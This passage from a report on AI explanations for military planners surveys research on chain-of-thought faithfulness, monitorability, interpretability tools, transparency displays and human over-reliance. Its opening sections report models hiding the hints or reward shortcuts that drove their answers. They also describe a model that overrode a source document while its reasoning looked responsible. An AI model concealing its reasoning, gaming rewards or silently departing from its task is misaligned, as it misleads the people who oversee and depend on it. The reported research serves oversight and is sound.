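In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young notes that, in the same work, unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, and models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

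Those models are now old, and later ones vary widely. Young gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced their answers, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. They acknowledged only 53.9% of influential sycophancy hints, in which somebody suggests an answer. This is a concern for a headquarters, where the commander's preference for blocking the bridge may well be in the file. The model could lean towards Plan A because of that preference and then cite the fuel trucks as the reason.

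The exact rates depend on how the responses are classified. Three methods gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same responses. A rougher keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers, so an officer who sees only the final summary could miss most of them.

Reading the model's reasoning is not always enough, however. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that were told to follow a source document but replaced its content with their own judgement. In 65.1% of a Claude Sonnet model's reasoning on what the paper calls opposing sources, the model argued that the source was misinformation, and its output then departed from the source. The reasoning looked responsible, and a reader who had not seen the original instruction could not tell that the model had abandoned its task. An officer who asks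 for a summary of a captured enemy order needs to know what the order contains, even if the model considers it false.

### Whether an explanation predicts the next answer

Explanations can be useful even if they are incomplete. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model would do in a similar case. They measured this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover. Other models acted as the observers and predicted each answer with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

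gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 6 of the 20 percentage points available. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they decide. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every observer made the wrong prediction after reading them.

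One of those came from GPT-5.2, which had to choose between letting a vehicle carry straight on and kill four men, or making it swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry straight on, and its stated reasons were that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An officer might likewise read that a system avoids exposing reserves, and rely on that rule when the system does not follow it.

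Models may have information about themselves that outsiders lack. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict both their own behaviour and each other's, and found no sign of such an advantage. The question remains open, so it would be unwise to trust a model's explanation just because the model is explaining itself.

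### How training can hide the reasons

Training a model's written reasoning to look better can make it less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without properly doing the task. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

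*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during the run. In a similar run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and not part of any released model, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Even so, a contractor who marked down summaries for phrases like "this is a guess" might see fewer such phrases even though the system guessed just as often.

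*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, warns that reading a model's written reasoning is an imperfect way to oversee AI and that this reasoning might not remain informative. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) offers some reassurance, because a model with little control over what it writes while reasoning is less able to hide anything there.

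By November the outlook was worse, as OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning as they become more capable. Better models can do more without writing anything down, and some kinds of training increase their control over what they write. OpenAI cautions that these two abilities are imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model.

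A public argument about OpenAI's Astra model had already begun in September. The model reportedly uses "recurrent depth", which lets a network repeat part of its internal computation before writing the next word. Safety researchers said that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable (Kahn, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, 2026).

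Training can also make reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for writing reasoning that better helped an observer predict the output. This helped with three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor because of other training. Because faithfulness can change with each new version of a model, an officer's staff has to repeat the tests after every upgrade.

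### Why false explanations persuade

People do not reliably notice when an explanation supports a wrong answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found language models' explanations of incorrect answers persuasive. Ajwani and colleagues named this effect "adversarial helpfulness" in 2025, because the explanation helps a wrong answer look right. The effect fits an earlier finding by Steyvers and colleagues that readers trusted longer explanations more.

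These studies concern wrong answers, and a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation. But an unfaithful explanation looks the same as a faithful one, so people have no obvious reason to trust it less. Expertise gives some protection, since a doctor may notice flawed medical reasoning that impresses a patient. An air officer reviewing a plan that uses naval weapons is more like the patient. Jacovi and Goldberg also cite evidence that even experts trust explanations too readily.

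### Checking the claims instead

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate, rather than an account of how the model reached its answer. A lawyer's case for a client can be sound even if something else convinced the lawyer. At the bridge, the summary might cite three pieces of evidence, each linked to a report: an open road, a battalion 60 kilometres away and fuel trucks moving east. If the officer checks all three and they justify blocking the bridge, it matters little whether the software used them to reach its answer.

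This reply works only for claims that the officer can check in the time available. Even if all three claims are true, the summary could omit an intercepted message that puts the battalion in barracks, and checking the claims would not reveal the omission. The officer also cannot use a photograph to check the 70% itself or the weight that the software gave to casualties.

An unfaithful reason is also dangerous when new information arrives. Suppose the officer learns that the patrol was mistaken and there were no fuel trucks. The officer believes the forecast relied on them and lowers it from 70% to 44%. If the commander's weights put the switching point at 52%, as in the earlier example with three points per casualty, the officer changes from Plan A to Plan B. But the system never used the truck report, so the forecast should have stayed at 70% and Plan A remained the better choice.

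Herrewijnen and colleagues accept part of this objection. They want explanations to be both faithful and useful, and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". That seems too strong when the officer has independently confirmed what the explanation claims, but it is right for any decision that depends on knowing what the software used.

### Looking inside the network

Inspecting a network's activations does not depend on what the model writes, so it might avoid these problems. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for this. One answers questions about activations, another describes them in ordinary language, and the third, a *sparse autoencoder*, breaks them into simpler, labelled features. An AI agent had to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, using either the conversation alone or the conversation and one of the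 tools.

None of the tools improved the predictions. This was true for agents from three companies, and remained true after another AI spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools. The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour it caused, but not the connection between them. Descriptions from the ordinary-language tool stated that connection for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. At the bridge, such a tool might show that the network represented "fuel trucks" and "advance" without showing whether one had led to the other.

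The main tests used two fairly small open models, and better tools may get better results. The same kinds of tool also helped in earlier experiments to find things that researchers had trained a model to hide, such as a secret word. The word stood out inside the network because it appeared nowhere in the conversation. Engineers could use these tools to look for sabotage before a headquarters installs a model, although success in such experiments depends on how the researchers trained the hidden behaviour.

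In 2026, internal inspection is more useful to the engineers who approve a system than to the officer who has to approve Plan A. It also requires access to the network, which a commercial supplier may not provide. Rerunning the forecast with altered evidence doesn't require that access and is fairly cheap. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues, with 5 to 15 experiments, cost about one or two dollars. Planning software could run a few of these tests before the officer sees the screen and print the result beside each reason: "Fuel trucks seen moving east. Forecast without this report: 70%."

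## Layered explanation on the operator's screen and its effect on performance

An officer with ten minutes cannot read every faithful reason as well as the forecasts, alternatives and data gaps, so designers have to decide what the screen shows first, what it keeps behind a button and what it leaves out. Researchers at the US Army's research laboratory have sorted this information into levels, and they and others have tested how people perform as a display adds each level.

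### Three levels

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) starts from the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means and projects what will happen next. The paper lists what a display should show about the software to support each of these. *Transparency* here means how much of a system's goals, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty the operator can see.

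| Level | What it covers | At the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's goal, its current state and the action it proposes | "Stop the battalion crossing. Plan A: blocking force leaves at 14:00, in position by 17:00." |
| 2 | The reasons for the action, and the limits the system worked within | "Plan A does better if the enemy comes (80% against 30%). Plan B is better only if the chance of arrival is below one in three." |
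| 3 | What the system expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "70% chance of arrival by 02:00. Plan A succeeds 71% of the time. Evidence weak: newest image 30 hours old." |

The reasons on level 2 can be shown graphically instead of as text. Chen and colleagues describe a map on which vehicles that can reach the target sooner have larger icons, and vehicles with less suitable equipment have fainter ones. If the software passes over the closest vehicle, its large but faint icon shows the operator at a glance that it could arrive soon but is less suitably equipped.

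In Endsley's account each stage builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate. They suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and the expected result. At the bridge that would be "Plan A, 71%" with a note about the evidence, and the officer could not tell from this what would make Plan B better. The Army-backed experiments added the levels in order and did not test levels 1 and 3 without level 2, so they cannot show whether people could safely do without the reasons.

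The levels also overlap. Chen and colleagues list a system's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. They discuss an out-of-date weather report under level 3, but in a later experiment the age of a report was part of the level 2 reasons. Two displays described as "level 2" may therefore show different kinds of information.

Chen and colleagues want transparency to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. They do not expect it to make people trust a system more, and if the system is unreliable, seeing more of it should make them trust it less. An operator can also be right to reject a recommendation but replace it with something that doesn't work. An officer who correctly turned down Plan A and then sent the force to the wrong bridge would count as an error.

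### Choosing between two plans

The experiments closest to the officer's task come from IMPACT, a Pentagon-funded project on software that helps one person manage many unmanned vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of vehicles through 24 missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a back-up. Participants completed eight missions with level 1 alone, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels.

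In each set of eight, the agent's first choice was wrong three times because it lacked outside information, such as new intelligence or a change in what the commander wanted. Someone who always took the first choice would have been right 62.5% of the time.

Participants did best with all three levels of explanation. They accepted more of the good recommendations and rejected more of the bad ones, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. Designers had reason to expect a worse result, since a fuller screen normally takes longer to read.

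It also fits the earlier argument that explanations help most when the officer has information the system lacks. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the Army's experiments, explains that if an agent lists the three constraints behind its plan, a person who knows that one of them no longer matters could tell it to plan again without that one. But the participants could only pick a plan, so the experiment did not test this kind of correction.

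Mercado and colleagues put uncertainty on level 3 with the predictions, so their results could not show which of the two had helped. In a follow-up, Kimberly Stowers and colleagues separated them. One display had levels 1 and 2, another added predictions, and the fullest also added uncertainty. Participants again chose best with the fullest display and did not report more workload, but this time they took longer to decide.

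The clear improvement was between the first display and the fullest one, which is weaker evidence that showing uncertainty helps on its own. Participants also rated the fullest display the least usable of the three. A headquarters that chose software by user preference might therefore reject the display that led to the best decisions. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* reports a similar benefit in a base-defence task where the fullest display combined reasons with the uncertainties in each plan.

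### Convoy routes and the age of a report

Giving reasons made a larger measured difference in a study of convoy routes, but adding one more detail removed most of the benefit. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016) describes two experiments in which a software agent called RoboLeader suggested detours for a convoy of three vehicles.

Sixty people, aged 18 to 32, completed the first experiment. Each drove three simulated missions of about half an hour while watching camera feeds for threats and answering a commander's questions. RoboLeader suggested 18 detours in all, and six were wrong. Participants could catch these by reading the commander's messages, which sometimes reported that a danger on the original route had passed.

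One group of 20 saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third group also saw how long ago RoboLeader had received the information (for example, one hour).

| What participants saw | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Good suggestions rejected (of 12) | Trust score (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 (54%) | 0.85 (7%) | 58.6 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 (19%) | 1.10 (9%) | 54.4 |
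| Suggestion, reason and age of report | 2.65 (44%) | 0.75 (6%) | 61.6 |

Showing participants the reason for a suggestion cut the number of wrong suggestions they accepted by almost two-thirds. Adding the age of the report reversed most of that reduction. Both changes were statistically significant, but the differences in how many good suggestions participants rejected were not. Wright found no significant difference in workload, either in participants' own ratings or in measurements of their eyes.

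Trust was lowest in the group that made the best decisions and highest in the group that saw how old the report was. A contractor's survey showing that officers trust a new display would therefore be poor evidence that they use it well.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both the original route and the alternative. Seeing RoboLeader's reasons made little difference to how often they accepted wrong suggestions, but seeing the age of the report again seemed to make them accept more. The effects also varied more from person to person, and people who scored low on a questionnaire about complacency towards machines coped better with the extra detail. Comparing the two experiments, Wright found that people with more information about their surroundings rejected more of RoboLeader's suggestions, whatever the display showed. An officer who can already see both the road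 and the reserve's position may gain less from the software's reasons than one who has only the screen.

### What this means for showing data age

The workload measurements don't support Wright's expectation that too much detail would overload people. The problem was more likely that the age of the information was hard to interpret. An hour after a report, fog may have lifted but a roadblock is probably still there. The age was also useful only when compared with the time of the commander's latest message. A participant who read "1 hour" as "recent" might have felt safer accepting the detour, even though a newer message had made it unnecessary. Wright did not test a clearer version, so this remains a guess.

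Displays should still show the age of their data. Without it, the officer at the bridge would have no reason to doubt the 70%. But "Image 30 hours old" has the same weakness as Wright's display, because it leaves the officer to work out what 30 hours means for this forecast. The display should therefore show the age alongside the three-hour drive to the bridge and the system's track record with old images.

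Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ericka Rovira and colleagues used a simpler display. It marked each kind of information green, yellow or red according to its reliability, which fell as the information aged or sensor conditions worsened. When the task was demanding, performance fell less among people who saw the colours than among those who did not. This is encouraging, but the result does not isolate the effect of age, because the colours also reflected other causes of unreliability.

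A colour also doesn't show which kind of gap made the information unreliable. Chen and colleagues describe a more detailed icon that used panels and colours to show five kinds of evidence about risk, including missing information and disagreement. They warn that it would take a long time to learn and that two nearly identical versions could mean different things. It seems safer to describe the one or two gaps that could change the plan in plain words, and to use colour only to draw attention to them.

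### Understanding a robot in the squad

A third group of experiments measured what people understood rather than what they decided. They used an imaginary robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers and chose its own path. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 students into three groups. The first saw the robot's current status, the second also saw the areas that would help or hinder it, and the third saw all of this plus its predictions and uncertainty.

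The groups did not differ significantly in how well they answered questions about the situation, or in workload. Trust rose during the experiment only in the group shown status and reasons, and on only one of the surveys. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, so it may have missed smaller benefits. Boyce and colleagues still concluded that such displays could improve soldiers' awareness.

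In 2017 Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues tried again, this time having every participant use all four displays, which made small effects easier to detect. When the screen also showed the robot's predictions, people understood its reasons better and were better at predicting what it would do next. The choice of display accounted for only about 6% or 7% of the variation in scores, and workload did not rise.

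Predictions may have helped people understand *reasons* because a reason makes more sense next to its expected result. "Saving fuel" explains little by itself, but it is clear beside a forecast that the robot will otherwise run out before the rally point. The bridge display could likewise show "Plan B keeps the reserve free" next to the chance that the reserve will be needed.

The last display, which added uncertainty as a halo around icons on the map, produced no further gain. In the IMPACT experiments, participants made the best decisions with the fullest display, which included uncertainty. The tasks may explain the difference. Someone choosing between two plans can act on uncertainty by switching to the other plan, but Selkowitz's participants only had to follow what the robot was doing.

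### Evidence for and against, after Iran Air 655

Military researchers worked on this problem long before Chen and colleagues' model. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and military jets used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

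The ship's computers had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The large screens did not show its altitude, so someone had to read it from a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress may have played a major part, along with an unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack the crew expected.

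In 1990 the Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which produced a prototype display for officers judging whether an approaching aircraft was hostile. One part of the screen plotted the aircraft's altitude over time. Another listed the evidence for and against a possible assessment, such as "hostile", and the assumptions that assessment needed.

For Flight 655, the first list would have included the take-off from a partly military airfield, the course towards the ship and the failure to answer warnings. The second would have included the climb and the civilian transponder signal, and the third the assumption that the pilot could hear the warnings, some of which were sent on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. An officer who saw only the first list would have had a true and persuasive explanation for firing.

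Level 2 of Chen and colleagues' model covers reasons, constraints and trade-offs, but it doesn't specifically require evidence against the recommendation. A display could therefore satisfy the model while showing only the evidence in favour. At the bridge, the Navy's format would list the patrol's sighting under "for", the intercepted message placing the battalion in barracks under "against", and the open road under "assumed".

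Richard Kelly, Jeffrey Morrison and Susan Hutchins reported a test of the prototype in 1996. Eight teams of experienced naval officers worked through simulated encounters, using either their existing system alone or that system with the prototype. They had a better grasp of the situation when the prototype was available. The test is valuable because the participants did this work for a living. But the prototype combined several displays, so the improvement may have come more from the altitude plot, for example, than from the lists of evidence.

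### Which effects hold up

The best overview is *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022). They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 experiments, about half of them military. Eight of the experiments used Chen and colleagues' model. The review found that greater transparency generally tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload, both when people supervised a system and when they responded to its proposals, as they do when approving a plan.

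Two earlier reviews, each of five experiments, were less favourable. They found that more transparency did not consistently improve performance and that researchers disagreed about which information belonged on which level. The 2022 review also excluded technical reports, such as the one by Boyce and colleagues, whose experiment found no improvement in awareness. If disappointing results are more likely to stay in such reports, the published average will somewhat overstate the benefit.

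There is some evidence from other tasks that transparency helps people reject bad advice. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* cites an experiment by Aya Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. People relied on the swarm more when it was made more reliable, and rejected more of its mistakes when it was made more transparent.

Two more recent experiments suggest that the benefit may fail when people have another task to do. In 2023 Monica Tatasciore and colleagues asked people to choose unmanned vehicles for missions with the help of imperfect automated advice. Greater transparency improved their use of the advice when that was their only task. When they had a second task at the same time, greater transparency made them faster, more trusting and more inclined to agree with the machine. Wright's participants were also busy, and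 reasons still helped them, but the simulation paused while they decided whether to accept each detour. A headquarters cannot pause a battle, so an officer's position may be closer to that of Tatasciore's participants with two tasks.

The other experiment, by Isabella Gegoff and colleagues in 2024, varied how often the advice was right. Greater transparency made decisions faster and more accurate overall, and it stopped people from rejecting too much good advice when the aid was right 65% of the time. But it did not prevent the extra misuse of an aid that was right 90% of the time. People may check less when a system is usually right, and so may not read the reasons on the screen.

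A display of reasons that is clearly worthwhile with a poor planner may be much less useful with a good one. Most of the Army's experiments used advice that was wrong about a third of the time, and a headquarters would hope to buy something better. Suppose a planner produces 100 plans, only five of them unsound, and officers accept and reject them at the rates in Wright's first experiment. Officers who saw reasons would reject about two more unsound plans, but also about two more sound ones. If a third of the plans were unsound, they would reject about 12 more unsound plans and one or two more sound ones. The increase in wrongly rejected plans may be due to chance, and wrongly rejecting a plan often does less harm than carrying out a bad one.

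Most participants in the Army-backed experiments were students or other young civilians. They risked nothing by being wrong, and they dealt with one simple recommendation at a time. An officer may face a queue of complicated plans and know that lives depend on them. More realistic tests are possible. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes research in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, and the Navy used serving officers as participants in the 1990s.

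The agents were also scripted. Researchers wrote RoboLeader's messages in advance, so when a message gave fog as the reason for a detour, that was the real reason. People could check it against the commander's messages and reject the detour if the fog had cleared. The results may not carry over to a language model, because its stated reasons can differ from what produced its recommendation.

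## Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

When the convoy software RoboLeader gave reasons for its detours, people caught more of its mistakes. Researchers have run many more similar experiments on civilian tasks, with mostly less encouraging results. Explanations tend to make people follow advice more often, whether it is right or wrong.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People *over-rely* on a system when they accept wrong advice and *under-rely* on it when they reject right advice. One cause of over-reliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself.

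Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance, although *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns that it can do as much harm. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew rejected correct information from its combat system.

Suppose a planner produces 100 plans, of which 80 are sound and 20 unsound. Four officers review them under different conditions:

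| Officer | Sound plans approved (of 80) | Unsound plans approved (of 20) | All approvals | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees no explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Sees a persuasive explanation | 68 | 18 | 86 | 70 |
| Sees an informative explanation | 68 | 2 | 70 | 86 |
| Approves everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises approvals from 70 to 86, and this officer would probably report more trust in the software if surveyed. But the officer makes the same number of right decisions as with no explanation. The informative explanation leads to 16 more right decisions without changing the approval rate, so a contractor who measured only approvals would conclude that it had no effect.

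Counting right decisions can mislead too. The officer who approves everything makes ten more right decisions than the one who sees no explanation, because most of the plans are sound. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, does not count such compliance as appropriate. If carrying out an unsound plan does five times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, approving everything does 100 units of harm, compared with 70 for the officer with no explanation. A useful experiment therefore has to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

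### Explanations that make all advice more persuasive

Many early experiments used software that was much better than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with the software more often also improved their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by choosing questions on which people and software were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the software's answer and confidence score, and others also saw highlighted words or written reasons.

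The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, for example, people scored 88% with explanations and 89% with only the confidence score. Explaining the software's chosen answer tended to make people more accurate when that answer was right. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, it made them less accurate when the answer was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, explanations did help people reject wrong answers, possibly because most people could judge those reviews correctly without help. Explanations may therefore help most with mistakes that an officer would have caught anyway.

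The software in that experiment was weak by current standards, but people react similarly to more fluent explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

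| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Even so, explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came without sources, 28% of people who saw an explanation would have asked one, compared with 65% of those who saw no explanation. This is worrying for a headquarters, where asking questions is one of an officer's main protections against a bad plan.

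*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) found much the same in an experiment that asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that examined the photographs and technical specifications. Written explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 70% to 75%. People rejected 38% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40% without, a difference well within what chance could produce. Those given explanations made the right decision about 65% of the time. The advice was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by following all of it.

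Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have pooled the wider research twice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and expressed the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

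People's own ability made a large difference. In one set of experiments that the 2024 analysis cites, the software was 73% accurate both at identifying fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People working alone were right about the reviews only 55% of the time, and with the software they reached 69%, which was still worse than the software alone. They were right about the birds 81% of the time alone and 90% with the software. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine.

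Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. From 1,955 results in 420 papers, they found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the much smaller group of experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35.

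This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But when the software is better than the person, agreeing with it more often is enough to raise the score, so the gains do not show that explanations helped people reject wrong advice. The comparison was also exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Making an answer cheaper to check

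*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that explanations often fail because they don't. A clear account of the system's reasoning isn't enough by itself, because a reader could understand exactly why the software valued a car at a certain price and still not know whether the price was right.

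Mazes are a good test of this theory because an explanation can show for certain whether an answer is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. Software suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its proposed route highlighted, and that route passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

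Among 340 people, the line showing the route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance, presumably because following the line was much quicker than solving the maze. The researchers then gave other people the same route in words ("left, up, right"), which did not help because people had to trace it through the maze themselves.

In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Raising the reward for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. People apparently skip checking partly because they think it isn't worth the effort.

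If a route crosses a bridge too weak for the vehicles, planning software could use ordinary code to colour that stretch of the map red instead of stating the weight limit in a paragraph.

The links to sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment also made answers easier to check. When answers came without an explanation, adding links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the software was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Opening sources was also associated with spending about twice as long on a question. People who open sources may be more careful in general, so the links may not account for all of the difference in accuracy.

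Participants also caught some mistakes because the explanations contradicted themselves. One answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the population figures given with it put the share at about half. Participants agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it did not. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave readers with fewer clues that an answer is wrong.

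### Which parts of a plan an officer can check

Fok and Weld believe that most tasks do not let people verify an answer easily, and military plans are an obvious example. No explanation can prove at 14:00 that blocking the bridge will succeed. But the recommendation depends on smaller claims, and the officer can check some of them before the force leaves.

| Claim behind Plan A | Can the officer check it? |
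|---|---|
| The force can reach the bridge by 17:00 | Yes, from the distance, the speed and the state of the road |
| Plan A is better if the chance of arrival is above one in three | Yes, by arithmetic, if the success rates are right |
| The battalion has a 70% chance of arriving | Partly, from the record of similar predictions |
| Plan A succeeds 80% of the time if the enemy comes | Hardly, because it comes from a simulated fight |
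| Avoiding one casualty is worth three points of success | No, because this is a choice for the commander |

Explanations should therefore help officers reject plans with errors of fact, timing or arithmetic. In the DASH-2 trial, some tools chose the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. A display that put each sensor's limits next to the weather forecast would let even someone from another service see that error in seconds. Explanations protect much less against a wrong assumption about what the enemy intends. An officer who has confirmed three easy claims may also feel more confident about a fourth that nobody can confirm.

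Wrong advice is also harder to identify because a good plan can fail. Fok and Weld distinguish judging people by the outcome from judging them by whether their strategy was sensible. Even if all the estimates are correct, Plan A fails 29% of the time, and an officer who approved it before one of those failures has not over-relied on the software. This is another reason to test officers with planted faults instead of counting simulated defeats.

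### Deciding before the advice appears

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies for over-reliance into those meant to help people understand the AI system and those meant to make them consider the evidence for themselves. The best-known method of the second kind is *cognitive forcing*, which delays the advice or makes people do some work before they see it.

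Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after committing to an answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button to ask.

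| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Repeated the AI's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Advice delayed or on request | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Delaying the advice reduced over-reliance, but people still did far worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The delay made no significant difference to accuracy across all the meals. People who reported more trust in the AI tended to do worse when it was wrong.

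Tests with language models have given mixed results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment on three methods meant to improve reliance. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the model badly. If a warning makes people doubt all advice equally, they accept less wrong advice but also reject more correct advice.

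At the bridge, before it shows Plan A, the software could ask the officer to choose between blocking and waiting, and to name the fact that would change that choice. This would take perhaps a minute. In a campaign that strikes 340 targets a day, even a 30-second pause before each approval would add nearly three hours of waiting a day across all the officers involved. A headquarters under that pressure would probably be tempted to switch the pause off.

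### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that the recommendation itself is the problem, because people fixate on it. Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, in which the person picks an option to examine and the software lists the evidence for and against it. The software may remove unlikely options but does not have to choose the best one.

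Miller illustrates this with a screen for diagnosing skin lesions, which highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour count against it. An officer could examine Plan B in the same way, even though the software rates Plan A higher. A contrastive explanation would mostly give the officer reasons why Plan B is worse.

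Miller's paper contains no experiment, but Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of its proposal in 2024. People who received evidence for and against each possibility made more accurate decisions and relied less on the software than people who received a recommendation. They also rejected slightly more good advice.

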